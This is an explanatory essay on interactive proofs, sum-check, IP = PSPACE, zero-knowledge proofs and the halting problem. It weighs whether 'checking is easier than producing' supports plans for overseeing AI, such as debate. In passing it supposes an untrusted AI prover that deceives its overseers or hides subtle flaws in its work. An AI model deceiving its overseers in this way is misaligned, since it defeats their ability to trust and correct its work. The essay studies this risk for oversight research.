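# Do interactive proofs show that an answer can be checked without the insight that produced it?

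## What is being claimed, and why is complexity theory cited for it?

An interactive proof is a procedure in which a weak but trusted party, the verifier, questions a powerful but untrusted party, the prover, and then accepts or rejects the prover's claim. Computer scientists introduced the idea in 1985 within computational complexity theory, the study of how much time, memory and randomness it takes to solve a problem. They have since proved that a verifier with modest computing power can confirm answers it could not feasibly work out itself, even though the prover might give false answers.

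Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, cite this research in support of the hope that people can judge AI systems' work even when they could not do it themselves. They argue that some answers are hard to find but easy to check. If the work people want from a very capable system consists of such answers, people can confirm it without the insight that produced it. The existence of such answers is close to a mathematical fact, but most of the dispute is about whether the work people want from AI consists of them.

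### A small example and its vocabulary

Avi Wigderson's *Knowledge, Creativity and P versus NP* (2009) introduces factoring with the question of whether 1541 has a divisor between 2 and 50. Someone with pencil and paper would try 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and succeed at the ninth prime, 23, but checking the answer "23 times 67" takes a single multiplication.

At this size the saving hardly matters, but it becomes enormous when the number is the product of two 1,000-digit primes. Checking the factors then takes a split second, while finding them is practically impossible (Cook 2024, *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*). The gap comes from how the work grows with the number of digits. Schoolbook multiplication of two $n$-digit numbers takes about $n^2$ steps, while the steps in the fastest known factoring method grow roughly as $2^{n^{1/3}}$, which eventually overtakes every fixed power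 of $n$ (Aaronson 2011, *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*).

The prover here is whoever claims that 1541 has such a divisor, and the verifier is whoever does the multiplication. The number 23 is the witness, the extra information that makes the claim quick to check. The verifier also needs a rule for deciding whether any candidate answer is right. Here, the candidate must lie between 2 and 50 and divide 1541 without remainder. Such a rule is called an evaluation predicate, and this one is also a formal specification because it is precise enough for a machine to apply. In a Sudoku, the witness is the filled-in grid, and the predicate requires that every row, column and box contain each digit once and that the printed clues be unchanged.

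NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a verifier can check quickly. "Quickly" means in polynomial time, with the number of steps growing no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve quickly with no help. Every problem in P is also in NP. Nearly all complexity theorists believe that NP also contains problems outside P, a conjecture written P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

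NP problems are, by definition, those whose answers a verifier can check quickly. The conjecture that P ≠ NP would add only that some of them cannot be solved quickly. Factoring might still have a fast method, as Aaronson notes, even if the conjecture is true.

Complexity theorists require two guarantees of a proof system. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim. Soundness means that no prover can convince the verifier of a false one, except with small probability. Both hold without exception in the factoring example. A prover who knows the divisor can name it, and if the number had been 1543, which is prime, every candidate would have failed the division. Interactive proofs allow a small chance of error, which lets them verify claims far beyond NP. Soundness attracts people who worry about AI because it covers every possible prover, even a dishonest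 one with unlimited computing power, so the verifier does not have to trust the prover.

### What it takes to produce an answer

Cook observes that people ordinarily assume checking a solution means retracing the steps that generated it. Whether it does depends on which part of the producer's work we mean. Generative insight, or what it takes to produce an answer, includes at least the search that finds the answer, the reasoning that leads to it, and the concepts that frame it.

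Wigderson uses packing a car as an everyday example of an NP problem. The work is mostly search. With five suitcases, people try one arrangement after another, and with a hundred, the number of arrangements is astronomical. But anyone who sees the boot close on all the luggage knows that the packing works, without needing to know about the failed attempts.

A mechanic's diagnosis depends more on reasoning. A car clicks and will not start, but the headlights are bright, so he rules out the battery and decides the fault is a corroded cable to the starter motor. He cleans the cable, the owner turns the key and the engine runs. The owner did not need to follow the diagnosis to confirm that the repair worked.

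Concepts are harder for a checker to do without. For example, an accountant tells a café owner that the sandwiches lose money once their share of the overheads is counted. An owner who has never met the idea of an overhead sees sandwiches selling well every day and cannot tell whether the accountant is right. If the accountant had instead predicted that the bank balance would be higher by June without the sandwiches, the owner could have checked a bank statement. The accountant would have needed the concept of an overhead to arrive at either claim, but the owner needs it only to check the first, because the second can be understood without it.

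The three are easier to tell apart in mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy $X^n + Y^n = Z^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2, went unproved for over three centuries before Andrew Wiles wrote a 200-page proof. Wigderson guessed in 2009 that a version written out in full formal logic might run to 20,000 pages, and that a simple program could check it in a second. The program would not repeat the search for the proof, but it would go through the reasoning, or at least every step that was written down, since here the proof itself is the witness. It would need no understanding of the number theory, but only because people had already written the axioms, definitions and theorem in a language it could process.

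Complexity theorists describe P versus NP as a question about insight. Aaronson writes that if P equalled NP, it would be as if anyone able to appreciate a great symphony could also compose one. Wigderson contrasts the few who make discoveries with the many who can appreciate them afterwards, and argues that all of mathematics, much of engineering and the central tasks of science fall into NP. His argument requires that somebody can formalise how people recognise a good answer, and he is optimistic that this can be done. His best example is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. It produces billions of collisions per second, and fewer than one in a million carry new information, so physicists had to write programs that decide immediately which to keep. The example shows that scientists can make a tacit judgement explicit when they have to. But selecting data worth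 a second look is much less than recognising a correct theory, and nobody has offered a comparable program for judging symphonies.

### Who makes the argument

The best-known slogan for the inference is Jan Leike's "evaluation is easier than generation". Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, used it in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* to defend a plan in which AI systems would do most alignment research and people would concentrate on evaluating it. He first appeals to NP, arguing that since most computer scientists believe P and NP differ, there is a large class of problems for which the principle holds formally. The rest of his evidence comes from everyday life. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could not play in, buyers can compare smartphones they could not build, and employers can assess staff in far less time than the staff spend working.

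Leike's essay treats cryptography as an exception, because it is easy to encrypt a picture of a dog but very hard to tell whether a given string of bits is an encrypted picture of a dog. Yet the factoring example is also cryptographic, and there the answer is easier to check than to find. The same is true of digital signatures, as an audience member objected when Leike repeated the principle in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. Signatures are very hard to produce without the secret key, but everyone can verify them. Cryptographers depend on both kinds of task, so the field as a whole doesn't support either side.

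Leike's most quantitative evidence in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* concerns peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review, and reports that two independent committees still agree on acceptance or rejection 77% of the time. But two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the submissions, roughly the usual rate, would already agree 62.5% of the time. Agreement is also evidence only that reviewers respond to the same things in a paper, which may not include whether it is correct. Leike grants that his examples do not imply that the principle holds for alignment research, though he thinks they strongly suggest it. He adds that work built to deceive may be much harder to evaluate. If reviewers cannot safely run suspect code, he says, rewriting it from scratch could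 be easier than finding the hidden flaw.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) makes the comparison with complexity classes more explicit. The paper proposed debate, a protocol in which two competing provers argue for opposite answers before a verifier. It compares tasks that a person can demonstrate, such as labelling an image, to P, and tasks that a person can judge but not perform, such as a backflip by an oddly built robot, to NP. To make the comparison exact, it replaces the human with $H$, a polynomial-time algorithm that takes in a statement and returns true or false. Answering a question $q$ directly is then $H(q)$. Judging an answer is $\exists x.\,H(q,x)$, which means that $H$ accepts some witness $x$, and the AI system must find that witness.

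That substitution introduces most of what is contestable in the inference. $H$ is a fixed program that always gives the same verdict on the same input, and its verdict defines what counts as right. A human judge has neither property. Irving and colleagues call their complexity arguments "analogies only" and say that whether debate works with real people needs extensive testing. They also don't think simple checking will be enough. If AlphaZero, a program that plays Go far better than any human, shows a person its chosen move, the person can't assess it without being about as strong as AlphaZero. This is part of their case for adding a second prover that argues back.

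Later theoretical work keeps the framework and repairs parts of it. The 2018 argument let the honest debater compute for an exponential number of steps, which no real system could do. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number. Work on the framework continues, and *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) cites both papers.

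In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, given in 2022 halfway through a year at OpenAI, Aaronson discusses interactive proofs in the strict sense, where a very weak verifier can check a much more powerful and untrustworthy prover by asking it questions. He recalls that OpenAI staff cited theorems about these proofs when they recruited him, because they thought the theorems were an excellent model for AI safety, with a powerful AI as the prover. He says the heart of the problem with this approach is that people mostly know how to verify a program only when they can state mathematically what it is supposed to do, and "the AI not killing humans" is very hard to state that way.

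John Wentworth, also an alignment researcher, and several others deny that the results carry over at all. They object that NP contains only problems whose answers are easy to check, so citing it assumes that alignment work is easy to check, which is what is in doubt.

### Easier, easy, and free of the producer's concepts

"Checking is easier than producing" compares the effort of two tasks without specifying how much either takes. Mathematicians took a couple of years to verify Wiles's proof, which is very little compared with three centuries of failed attempts but still far more work than an outsider could manage. "Checking is easy" is a claim about the effort of checking alone, relative to what a particular checker can do. It can be true even when checking is no easier than producing. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of adding two 900-digit numbers,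 where verifying the sum takes about as much work as computing it, but a computer can do either instantly. Both claims fail for some tasks. Wei notes that anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it does people any good would take years.

An overseer needs checking to be easy for people in the time they have. Leike's slogan is only that checking is easier, and he seems well aware of the difference. His talk starts from the premise that the range of tasks humans can reliably evaluate does not grow as AI improves. He hopes to close the gap with AI assistants that, for instance, point to a suspected bug in a program, so that a person only has to confirm it. Asked about harder cases, he wonders whether anyone has a good system for telling which economic policies are good. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* makes a similar distinction within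 alignment research and is most optimistic about the parts that experiments and formal methods can test.

Neither claim settles whether the checker can do without the producer's concepts. A radiologist may confirm a colleague's reading of an X-ray in seconds, but only because she has the same training. A clerk with a rulebook could in principle verify a 20,000-page formal proof without understanding any of it, though it might take years. Leike remarks that one need not understand a chess player's strategy to see who won. That is true because the rules of chess define winning in terms of pieces and squares, which a beginner already knows.

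NP problems have the same feature. The predicate is in terms that the verifier can apply, so the verifier can check a witness without knowing whatever concepts the prover used to find it. Computing power has little to do with this. The café owner has no such rule for checking the claim about overheads, and more hours with the till receipts will not help until somebody explains what an overhead is.

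## How can a verifier check an answer it could not have found?

### Claims without a known witness

A prover can show that a solution exists by handing over a witness, such as a divisor or a filled-in grid. It is harder to see what the prover could hand over to show that a problem has no solution, or that it has exactly 4,000. A list of 4,000 solutions would show that there are at least that many, but it would not rule out others.

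László Babai's *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* illustrates the difficulty with a fable. King Arthur orders Merlin, an all-knowing magician whom he does not trust, to marry off 150 knights and 150 ladies so that every couple like each other. Merlin sees at once that no pairing works, but the number of possible pairings has 263 digits, so Arthur could never check them all. Using a theorem by the mathematician Dénes Kőnig, Merlin names 79 knights who between them like only 78 of the ladies. Arthur can check this and see that one of the 79 must stay single. Next Arthur asks for a seating plan in which no knight at the Round Table sits beside someone he will fight. Again none exists, but nobody knows a short proof of this that Merlin could show Arthur, and Merlin goes to prison.

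Complexity theorists put such "no solution" claims in a class called co-NP, and most of them doubt that all these claims have short proofs. A verifier can check some claims with no known witness by asking random questions. A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them. Suppose a prover claims that two graphs differ, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed how to check this in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, although nobody knows whether the problem is in NP. The verifier secretly flips a coin to choose one of the graphs, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which graph the shuffled copy came from. If the graphs differ, a powerful prover can always tell. If they are the same graph with different labels, the copy doesn't reveal which one the verifier chose, so the prover can only guess. The chance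 of guessing correctly in all of 20 rounds is less than one in a million.

The verifier never compares the graphs itself. But the method depends on a property that few other problems share. The sum-check protocol, found in 1989, covers far more problems.

### Turning logic into arithmetic

A simple burglar alarm sounds if the door sensor or the window sensor trips, unless the system is off. If $x_1$ stands for "the door sensor trips", $x_2$ for "the window sensor trips" and $x_3$ for "the system is off", then the alarm sounds when "($x_1$ or $x_2$) and not $x_3$" is true. Three of the eight combinations of true and false make the alarm sound, because when the system is on, the door sensor, the window sensor or both can trip.

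Anybody can check eight combinations by hand. A formula with 300 variables has about $2 \times 10^{90}$ of them, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and nobody knows a fast way to count how many make an arbitrary formula true. The protocol works the same way at both sizes.

It begins with a translation of the formula into a polynomial. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. Then "not $a$" becomes $1-a$, and "$a$ and $b$" becomes the product $ab$. Since "$a$ or $b$" means that $a$ and $b$ are not both false, it becomes $1-(1-a)(1-b)$, which simplifies to $a+b-ab$. The alarm formula turns into

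$$g(x_1,x_2,x_3) = (x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2)(1-x_3).$$

This polynomial equals 1 for each combination that sets off the alarm and 0 for the others, so adding its values over all eight combinations gives the count.

The translation helps because $g$ also has a value at inputs such as $x_1 = 5$, which mean nothing for an alarm. Both parties do arithmetic modulo 101, keeping only the remainder after division by 101, so $-23$ becomes 78. Any prime above 8, the largest possible count, would keep the possible counts distinct.

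The extra inputs matter because two different polynomials of degree $d$ in one variable agree at no more than $d$ points, just as two different straight lines cross at most once. A false table of the formula's values might differ from the true table in only one of $2 \times 10^{90}$ rows, and checking a random row would almost certainly miss the error. But a false polynomial of low degree differs from the true one almost everywhere, so checking a single random point will very probably expose it.

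### An honest count

The prover claims that the eight values of $g$ add up to 3. In each round the parties replace one variable with a random number, until the verifier has a claim it can test directly.

In the first round the prover leaves $x_1$ open, as $X$, and adds up $g$ over the four combinations of $x_2$ and $x_3$. The terms with $x_3 = 1$ vanish. With $x_3 = 0$, the term for $x_2 = 0$ is $X$ and the term for $x_2 = 1$ is 1, so the prover sends $X+1$. The verifier cannot quickly tell whether this is the right polynomial, but it can check that the polynomial's values at 0 and 1, which are 1 and 2, add up to the claimed total of 3. The verifier then draws a random number between 0 and 100, say 5, and works out that $X+1$ is 6 there. This replaces the claim about eight values with a claim about four, that $g(5, x_2, x_3)$ adds up to 6.

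In the second round the prover leaves $x_2$ open and sends $5-4X$. Its values at 0 and 1 are 5 and 1, which add up to 6 as they should. The verifier draws 7, and $5-28$ is $-23$, or 78. In the third round the prover sends $78(1-X)$, whose values at 0 and 1 are 78 and 0 and add up to 78. The verifier draws 10, and $78 \times (-9)$ is $-702$, which leaves a remainder of 5.

No variables remain, and the prover is now committed to the claim that $g(5,7,10) = 5$. The verifier knows the formula for $g$, so it substitutes the numbers itself:

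$$(5+7-35)(1-10) = (-23)(-9) = 207,$$

which leaves a remainder of 5 on division by 101. It accepts.

The verifier evaluated $g$ at only one point, which did not describe a possible state of the alarm. With 300 variables, it would run 300 rounds of short checks and still evaluate the polynomial only once. It would learn how many combinations satisfy the formula without learning which ones do. Producing the honest polynomials can take the prover an enormous amount of work, but the verifier does none of it.

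### A false count

Now let the prover claim that the count is 4. It can't send $X+1$, because the values at 0 and 1 would add up to 3 and the verifier would reject at once. It has to send some other polynomial, and $2X+1$ passes the check, with values 1 and 3. But at the verifier's random point, 5, this polynomial is 11, while the true one is 6. The prover must therefore defend a new false claim in the second round, that the four remaining values add up to 11. If it goes on choosing polynomials that pass each check, the exchange might run like this:

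| Round | Sum to defend | True polynomial | Polynomial sent | Challenge | True value | Claimed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | $X+1$ | $2X+1$ | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| 2 | 11 | $5-4X$ | $X+5$ | 7 | 78 | 12 |
| 3 | 12 | $78(1-X)$ | $12(1-X)$ | 10 | 5 | 94 |

The prover ends up claiming that $g(5,7,10)$ is 94. The verifier computes 5 and rejects.

The prover could have escaped detection only through a lucky challenge. The polynomials $2X+1$ and $X+1$ agree only at $X=0$. If the verifier had drawn 0, both would have given 1, and the prover could have answered truthfully from then on without anyone noticing the original lie. The chance of that was 1 in 101. The verifier can see from the formula that each true polynomial has degree at most 1, and it rejects anything of higher degree. So however the prover chooses its false polynomials, each can match the true one at no more than one of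 the 101 possible challenges. Over three rounds, the prover's chance of success is at most $3/101$, or about 3%.

A larger prime makes the verifier less likely to accept a false claim. Babai's general bound is that, for a formula of length $n$ with $k$ variables and challenges drawn from $N$ numbers, a false claim survives with probability less than $nk/N$. A formula of length 10,000 with 300 variables needs a prime above $2^{300}$ to keep all the possible counts distinct. Such a prime has about 91 digits, which computers handle easily, and it brings the probability of error below $10^{-83}$. The bound holds however powerful or devious the prover is.

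The check depends on the prover sending each polynomial before it sees the next challenge. A prover that knew the first challenge would be 5 could send $57X+24$. Its values at 0 and 1 are 24 and 81, which sum to 105, or 4 modulo 101, as the false claim requires. Its value at 5 is 309, or 6 modulo 101, which is the true value. The prover could then answer every later challenge honestly and still convince the verifier that the count is 4. Goldreich and colleagues note that without coin tosses, interactive proofs cover exactly the problems in NP, since a prover that can predict every question can write out the whole conversation in advance.

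### From counting to IP = PSPACE

The method first appeared in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, 1992), which applied it to a different problem, the permanent of a matrix. The permanent is defined like the determinant but without the minus signs. If a table of zeros and ones records which knights and ladies like each other, its permanent is the number of ways to pair everyone off so that each couple like each other. Arthur's first question was whether that number is zero.

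The permanent of an $N \times N$ matrix is a simple combination of the permanents of $N$ smaller matrices, so the prover can break one claim into $N$ smaller ones. Repeating this would produce too many claims to check, so the verifier merges them two at a time. Suppose the prover has stated the permanents of two matrices $C$ and $D$. The permanent of $C + x(D-C)$ is a low-degree polynomial in $x$ that equals the permanent of $C$ at $x=0$ and of $D$ at $x=1$. The prover sends what it claims is this polynomial, and the verifier checks that it matches the two stated values, then picks a random $x$. This leaves one claim, about the permanent of the matrix at that $x$, and if either original claim was false, the new one almost certainly is too. The process repeats with smaller and smaller matrices until one has a single entry, which the verifier can check directly.

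A known result turns every problem of counting solutions that are quick to check into a problem about permanents, so this protocol already covered counting the solutions of formulas. Babai and Fortnow, and also Adi Shamir, soon found the method used in the alarm example, which works with formulas directly.

Lund and colleagues recall that theorists generally believed interactive proofs reached little further than NP and could not handle the hardest "no solution" claims. An earlier result about oracles, black boxes that answer questions, had supported this belief. According to Babai, that changed in a month. On 27 November 1989 Noam Nisan e-mailed a few friends that he could verify permanents with the help of several provers. On 11 December Lund and colleagues found a protocol that needed only one prover, and they announced it two days later. Researchers then raced to find out how far the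 method could go, and Shamir found the answer on 26 December.

Shamir (1992), in *IP = PSPACE*, extended the method to PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Many of these problems resemble games. White can force a win if White has a move such that, for every reply by Black, White has a further move, and so on until White wins. In Shamir's version, the moves are the variables of a logical formula, with "for some" or "for every" in front of each. Every other problem in PSPACE can be translated into this one.

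Almost the same translation into arithmetic works here. "For some $x$" becomes the sum of the values at $x=0$ and $x=1$, and "for every $x$" becomes their product. The statement is true exactly when the result is not zero. But multiplying two polynomials can double the degree. After 30 occurrences of "for every", a polynomial could have a degree above a billion, and the verifier would have no time to read it. Shamir rewrote the formula so that fresh copies replace the old variables after each "for every", and no variable passes through more than two of these products. This keeps the degrees small, and the length of the new formula is at most about the square of the original length. The final number may still be too long to write down, so the prover also names a prime that does not divide it, and the arithmetic is done modulo that prime.

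The converse, that every problem with an interactive proof is in PSPACE, was already known. A computer can calculate the best possible prover's chance of convincing a given verifier by going through every possible conversation one after another, reusing the same memory each time. This may take exponential time, but it needs only polynomial memory.

IP is the name for the class of problems with interactive proofs, and the theorem that IP = PSPACE can now be put exactly. A yes-or-no problem belongs to PSPACE if and only if there is a verifier, which runs in polynomial time and can flip coins, such that

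- whenever the right answer is "yes", some prover gets the verifier to accept with probability at least 2/3;
- whenever the right answer is "no", every prover, however powerful, gets the verifier to accept with probability at most 1/3.

The fractions 2/3 and 1/3 are conventional. The verifier can make the chance of error arbitrarily small by running the protocol repeatedly and taking the majority result. In the alarm protocol and its descendants, an honest prover with a true claim always succeeds.

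The theorem does not settle whether the verifier really "could not have found" the answer. Nobody has proved that PSPACE contains any problem outside P, although nearly everyone believes that it does. Goldreich and colleagues say that interactive proofs are interesting only if the prover has a real advantage, and they assume that it does.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

In sum-check, the prover sends polynomials that the verifier could not have computed itself. But a prover can also convince a verifier without revealing any of its insight, as zero-knowledge proofs show. Goldreich and colleagues call a proof zero-knowledge if the verifier can efficiently compute nothing after the conversation that it could not have efficiently computed by taking the claim on trust.

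Their best-known example is the problem of giving each point of a graph one of three colours so that no edge has the same colour at both ends. This is an NP problem, with the colouring as the witness, and every other NP problem can be translated into it. A prover could convince the verifier by showing the colouring. *Self-Proving LLMs* (Gozon and Tian, 2026), notes on a lecture by Shafi Goldwasser and Orr Paradise, describes the protocol for convincing the verifier while keeping the colouring secret.

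In every round the prover first swaps the three colours at random, so that all the red points might become blue, all the blue ones green and all the green ones red. It then puts each point's colour in a separate locked box and gives the boxes to the verifier. Cryptographers call such a box a commitment. The verifier can't see inside, and the prover can't change the contents afterwards. The verifier picks one edge at random, the prover unlocks the boxes at its two ends, and the verifier rejects if the colours match. Then they start again with new boxes and a new swap. Without the swaps, the verifier could collect the colours edge by edge until it had the whole colouring.

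If the graph has no proper three-colouring, then however the prover fills the boxes, at least one edge is bad. With $E$ edges, the verifier finds a bad edge with probability at least $1/E$ in each round, so a cheating prover survives $k$ rounds with probability at most

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{E}\right)^k.$$

For a graph with 100 edges, one round misses a single bad edge 99% of the time. The cheater's chance of escaping detection falls to about 1 in 23,000 after 1,000 rounds and about 1 in 540 million after 2,000.

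The protocol in Manuel Blum's *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It* (1987) needs far fewer rounds. His main example is a Hamilton cycle, a round trip through a graph that visits every point exactly once, which is what Arthur wanted for his table. In each round, the prover scrambles the points and locks a complete description of the graph in boxes. The verifier then asks the prover either to open every box, which shows that they describe the right graph, or to open only the boxes along the cycle, which shows that they contain a cycle. A prover that doesn't know a cycle can prepare for one request but not both, so the verifier catches it half the time in each round, and its chance of passing 30 rounds is below one in a billion.

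To prove that the verifier learns nothing, cryptographers show that it could have produced the whole conversation without the prover. In the colouring protocol, the verifier first guesses which edge it will ask about. It puts two different random colours in the boxes at the ends of that edge, puts green in all the others and locks every box. Then it runs its own procedure for choosing an edge. If the choice matches the guess, it opens the two boxes, sees two different colours and keeps the record of that round. If not, it discards the attempt and tries again. On average, each round takes about as many attempts as there are edges. No efficient test can tell the finished record from that of a real conversation, because the boxes that would reveal the forgery stay locked. So anything the verifier could work out from talking to the prover, it could also have worked out from records it forged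 without knowing any colouring.

Anyone can forge a record of a successful conversation by discarding the failed attempts, but a real prover can't discard its failures. A successful conversation convinces the verifier because it chose the edges itself, at random, after the boxes had closed. A third person who sees only the record can't be sure of that, so the verifier can't use the record to prove the claim to anyone else.

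In practice, the locked boxes are encrypted messages, and the encryption relies on functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is the usual candidate. Cryptographers believe that such functions exist, but nobody has proved it.

On that assumption, Blum shows that the method works for any theorem with a proof in a standard logical system. His example, in 1986, was Fermat's Last Theorem, which Wiles had not yet proved. A mathematician with a formal proof could convince a verifier that the theorem is true and that she knows a proof, without revealing any of it. Lund and colleagues point out that, by Shamir's result, the same holds for all of PSPACE.

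### Where the insight went

A program that checks a formal proof still goes through all the written reasoning, but the verifier in a zero-knowledge proof does not. It doesn't need to know how the prover reached the answer, which could have been a lucky guess, or even whether the prover is a person or a program. Lund and colleagues apply this to software. A program that supposedly computes permanents can act as the prover, and the checker doesn't need to look at its code. The checker questions the program about various matrices, then either confirms its answer for the matrix in hand or establishes that the program makes mistakes somewhere.

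The verifier needs concepts of its own, but not the prover's. The protocol uses polynomials modulo a prime, which have nothing to do with burglar alarms, and the prover may have counted the combinations without them. A machine can carry out the verifier's steps without understanding polynomials. But anyone who wants to know why the machine's "accept" means the claim is true has to understand why two different polynomials rarely agree, or rely on someone who does.

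That understanding was hard to reach. Interactive proofs had existed for four years before anyone saw that polynomials could extend what they could prove, and the experts' intuition was that nothing could. Lund and colleagues say earlier research on testing programs inspired them. The fable has a smaller example. Arthur needs only common sense to see that 79 knights cannot marry 78 ladies. Kőnig's theorem established that Merlin can always find such a group when no full set of marriages exists, and without it he might not have known what to look for.

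Still, people only had to do this work once. The same argument about polynomials covers every formula, and since all PSPACE problems can be translated mechanically into formulas, it covers those too. A harder instance needs more rounds and longer numbers, but no new idea. I think this is the best part of the results for people who hope to oversee systems cleverer than themselves, because the insight the checker relies on does not have to grow as the prover's does.

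People must supply the statement afresh every time. At the end of the sum-check protocol the verifier evaluates $g$ itself, so it needs the right $g$. Suppose that whoever wrote the alarm formula forgot the off switch and left out "and not $x_3$". The true count for the shortened formula is 6. An honest prover would claim 6, every check would succeed, and the verifier would accept the wrong number for the alarm. Soundness would still hold, because it only protects the verifier against false claims about the formula it was given.

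This danger arose in practice in 2026. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, announced that future quantum computers could break the cryptography behind most cryptocurrencies with about a twentieth of the physical qubits previously estimated. Their team at Google kept the quantum circuits secret and published a zero-knowledge proof that it had them. Strictly, the proof certified that a particular program had examined a hidden circuit and found its resource requirements to be within certain limits. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) reported that bugs in that program could let a false claim pass the original check, but that Google's scientific claims were unaffected. Google has since fixed the bugs.

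Other researchers reproduced and improved the secret circuits within two months, according to *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026). A zero-knowledge proof hides everything except the truth of the statement, but knowing that such circuits exist may help someone decide whether to look for them.

Gozon and Tian informally interpret IP = PSPACE to mean that people can efficiently verify the solution to any problem they could dream of solving, even when the answer comes from a language model. This reading is generous, and the difficulties they list narrow it considerably. Somebody has to write the verifier by hand and prove that it is sound. The theorem guarantees that an honest prover exists but gives no method for training a model to be one, and a model trained on ordinary language can't be expected to produce the coefficients of polynomials. Some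 questions, such as what to say to one's professor, are also too ambiguous to verify until somebody turns them into formal statements.

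## Is checking always easier when the task is fully specified?

### Programs that halt

An exactly stated task is the best case for easy checking, because nobody can argue about what counts as a right answer. Wentworth argues that even then, checking an answer can be harder than producing one. His example is the task of writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops. Writing one is trivial, since it can just print "hello" and stop, but checking whether a given program halts can be extremely hard.

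A short program can try every combination of positive whole numbers $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ and exponents $n$ above 2, and stop if it finds that $X^n + Y^n = Z^n$. It halts only if Fermat's Last Theorem is false. A beginner could write it, but until Wiles finished his proof, nobody could be sure that it would run forever.

No general method can determine whether any given program halts. Suppose a program $H$ could always do so correctly. Then we could write a program $D$ that runs $H$ on $D$'s own text and does the opposite of what $H$ outputs. If $H$ outputs "halts", $D$ loops forever, and if $H$ outputs "runs forever", $D$ stops. Either way $H$ is wrong about $D$, so $H$ cannot exist. Alan Turing proved essentially this in 1936.

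Here the producer and the checker use the same predicate, "this program halts". But the producer can choose any program that satisfies it, while the checker has to decide whether whatever program it is given halts. Wentworth therefore objects to arguments from P ≠ NP, which concerns only problems whose answers are easy to check.

### What would make halting checkable

Some readers replied that Wentworth's producer does only half the job, because anyone who claims that a program halts should also give a reason. For the "hello" program, it is enough to say that it contains no loops. Giving a reason also helps in another example from the discussion. Anyone can multiply two 1,000-digit primes to produce a number with exactly two prime factors. Nobody knows a fast way to confirm this from the product alone, but a computer can confirm it quickly if the producer also supplies the primes.

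So a producer that knows why its answer is right can often make the answer easy to check. But some right answers have no reason that anyone could give. If a program halts, the complete record of its run proves that it does, though the record may be too long for anyone to read. But no fixed set of axioms and rules that never proves anything false can prove, of every program that runs forever, that it does. If one could, a checker could run any program while searching through all possible proofs. Eventually either the program would stop or a proof would turn up that it never will, so the checker would have a general method for deciding whether programs halt, which Turing showed to be impossible.

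Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *AI safety via debate*, replied that a checker doesn't have to decide every case. If he asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one of 6.000001 inches, he can ask for a taller one instead of looking for a better ruler. If he asks for a program that halts and gets one that searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic, he can reject it. Many websites similarly let users write only in a simpler formatting language than HTML, because it is hard to tell whether a piece of HTML is harmless.

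A checker that rejects every unclear answer can keep soundness by giving up some completeness. When checking whether programs halt, it accepts none that run forever but rejects some that halt. This is a small loss, because a programmer can nearly always add a counter that stops the program after a trillion steps. In other tasks, the unclear answers may be the valuable ones. The rules of Go define winning exactly, but a player who rejected every AlphaZero move she couldn't follow would play at about her own level.

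Wentworth replies to Christiano that a hostile producer would look for a program that seems clear but isn't. Such a program could fool a person who relies on a feeling that it obviously halts, and Christiano accepts that someone could hide a subtle problem in it. The trick cannot work against a mechanical rule such as "no loops, and no function that calls itself".

Another commenter objected that the halting example compares the wrong things. P and NP are classes of yes-or-no problems, in which the producer doesn't get to choose the instance. If a producer has a method that finds a proof whenever one exists and reports failure otherwise, a checker can ignore the producer's proof and run the same method itself. So for a fixed yes-or-no problem, the best way of checking never takes longer than the best way of solving.

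This argument is correct but helps an overseer very little, because the checker would need as much computing power as the producer, a copy of the producer's method, and grounds for trusting that method. Many real requests also look more like Wentworth's version. A customer wants some program that does a job, and the producer decides which one to deliver.

### Finding a flaw and ruling one out

A program finds the point halfway between two whole numbers by adding them and halving the sum. Like many programs, it stores each number in 32 bits, so it can't store anything above 2,147,483,647. If both inputs are 2,000,000,000, the answer should be 2,000,000,000 too. But the sum is too large to store, so it wraps round to −294,967,296, and the program returns −147,483,648.

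That pair of inputs is a witness for the claim that the program has a flaw, because anyone can run the program on it once and see that the answer is wrong. The claim that a program has no flaw covers every possible input. There are $2^{64}$ pairs of 32-bit numbers, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years. Someone who tested only small numbers would never see a failure.

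If $R(x)$ means that the program behaves correctly on input $x$, the two claims are

$$\exists x\, \neg R(x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \forall x\, R(x).$$

The left-hand claim is that some input makes the program misbehave, and the right-hand claim is that none does. If the program runs quickly and $R$ is a formal specification that a machine can apply quickly, "this code has a flaw" is in NP and "this code has no flaw" is in co-NP.

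Some claims about all inputs do have short proofs. Suppose a repaired program halves the difference between the two numbers and adds the result to the smaller one. If neither input is negative, no intermediate result can exceed the larger input, so nothing overflows. This short argument covers every permitted pair. Merlin's 79 knights were a short proof of the same kind, but he had no comparable proof for the seating plan.

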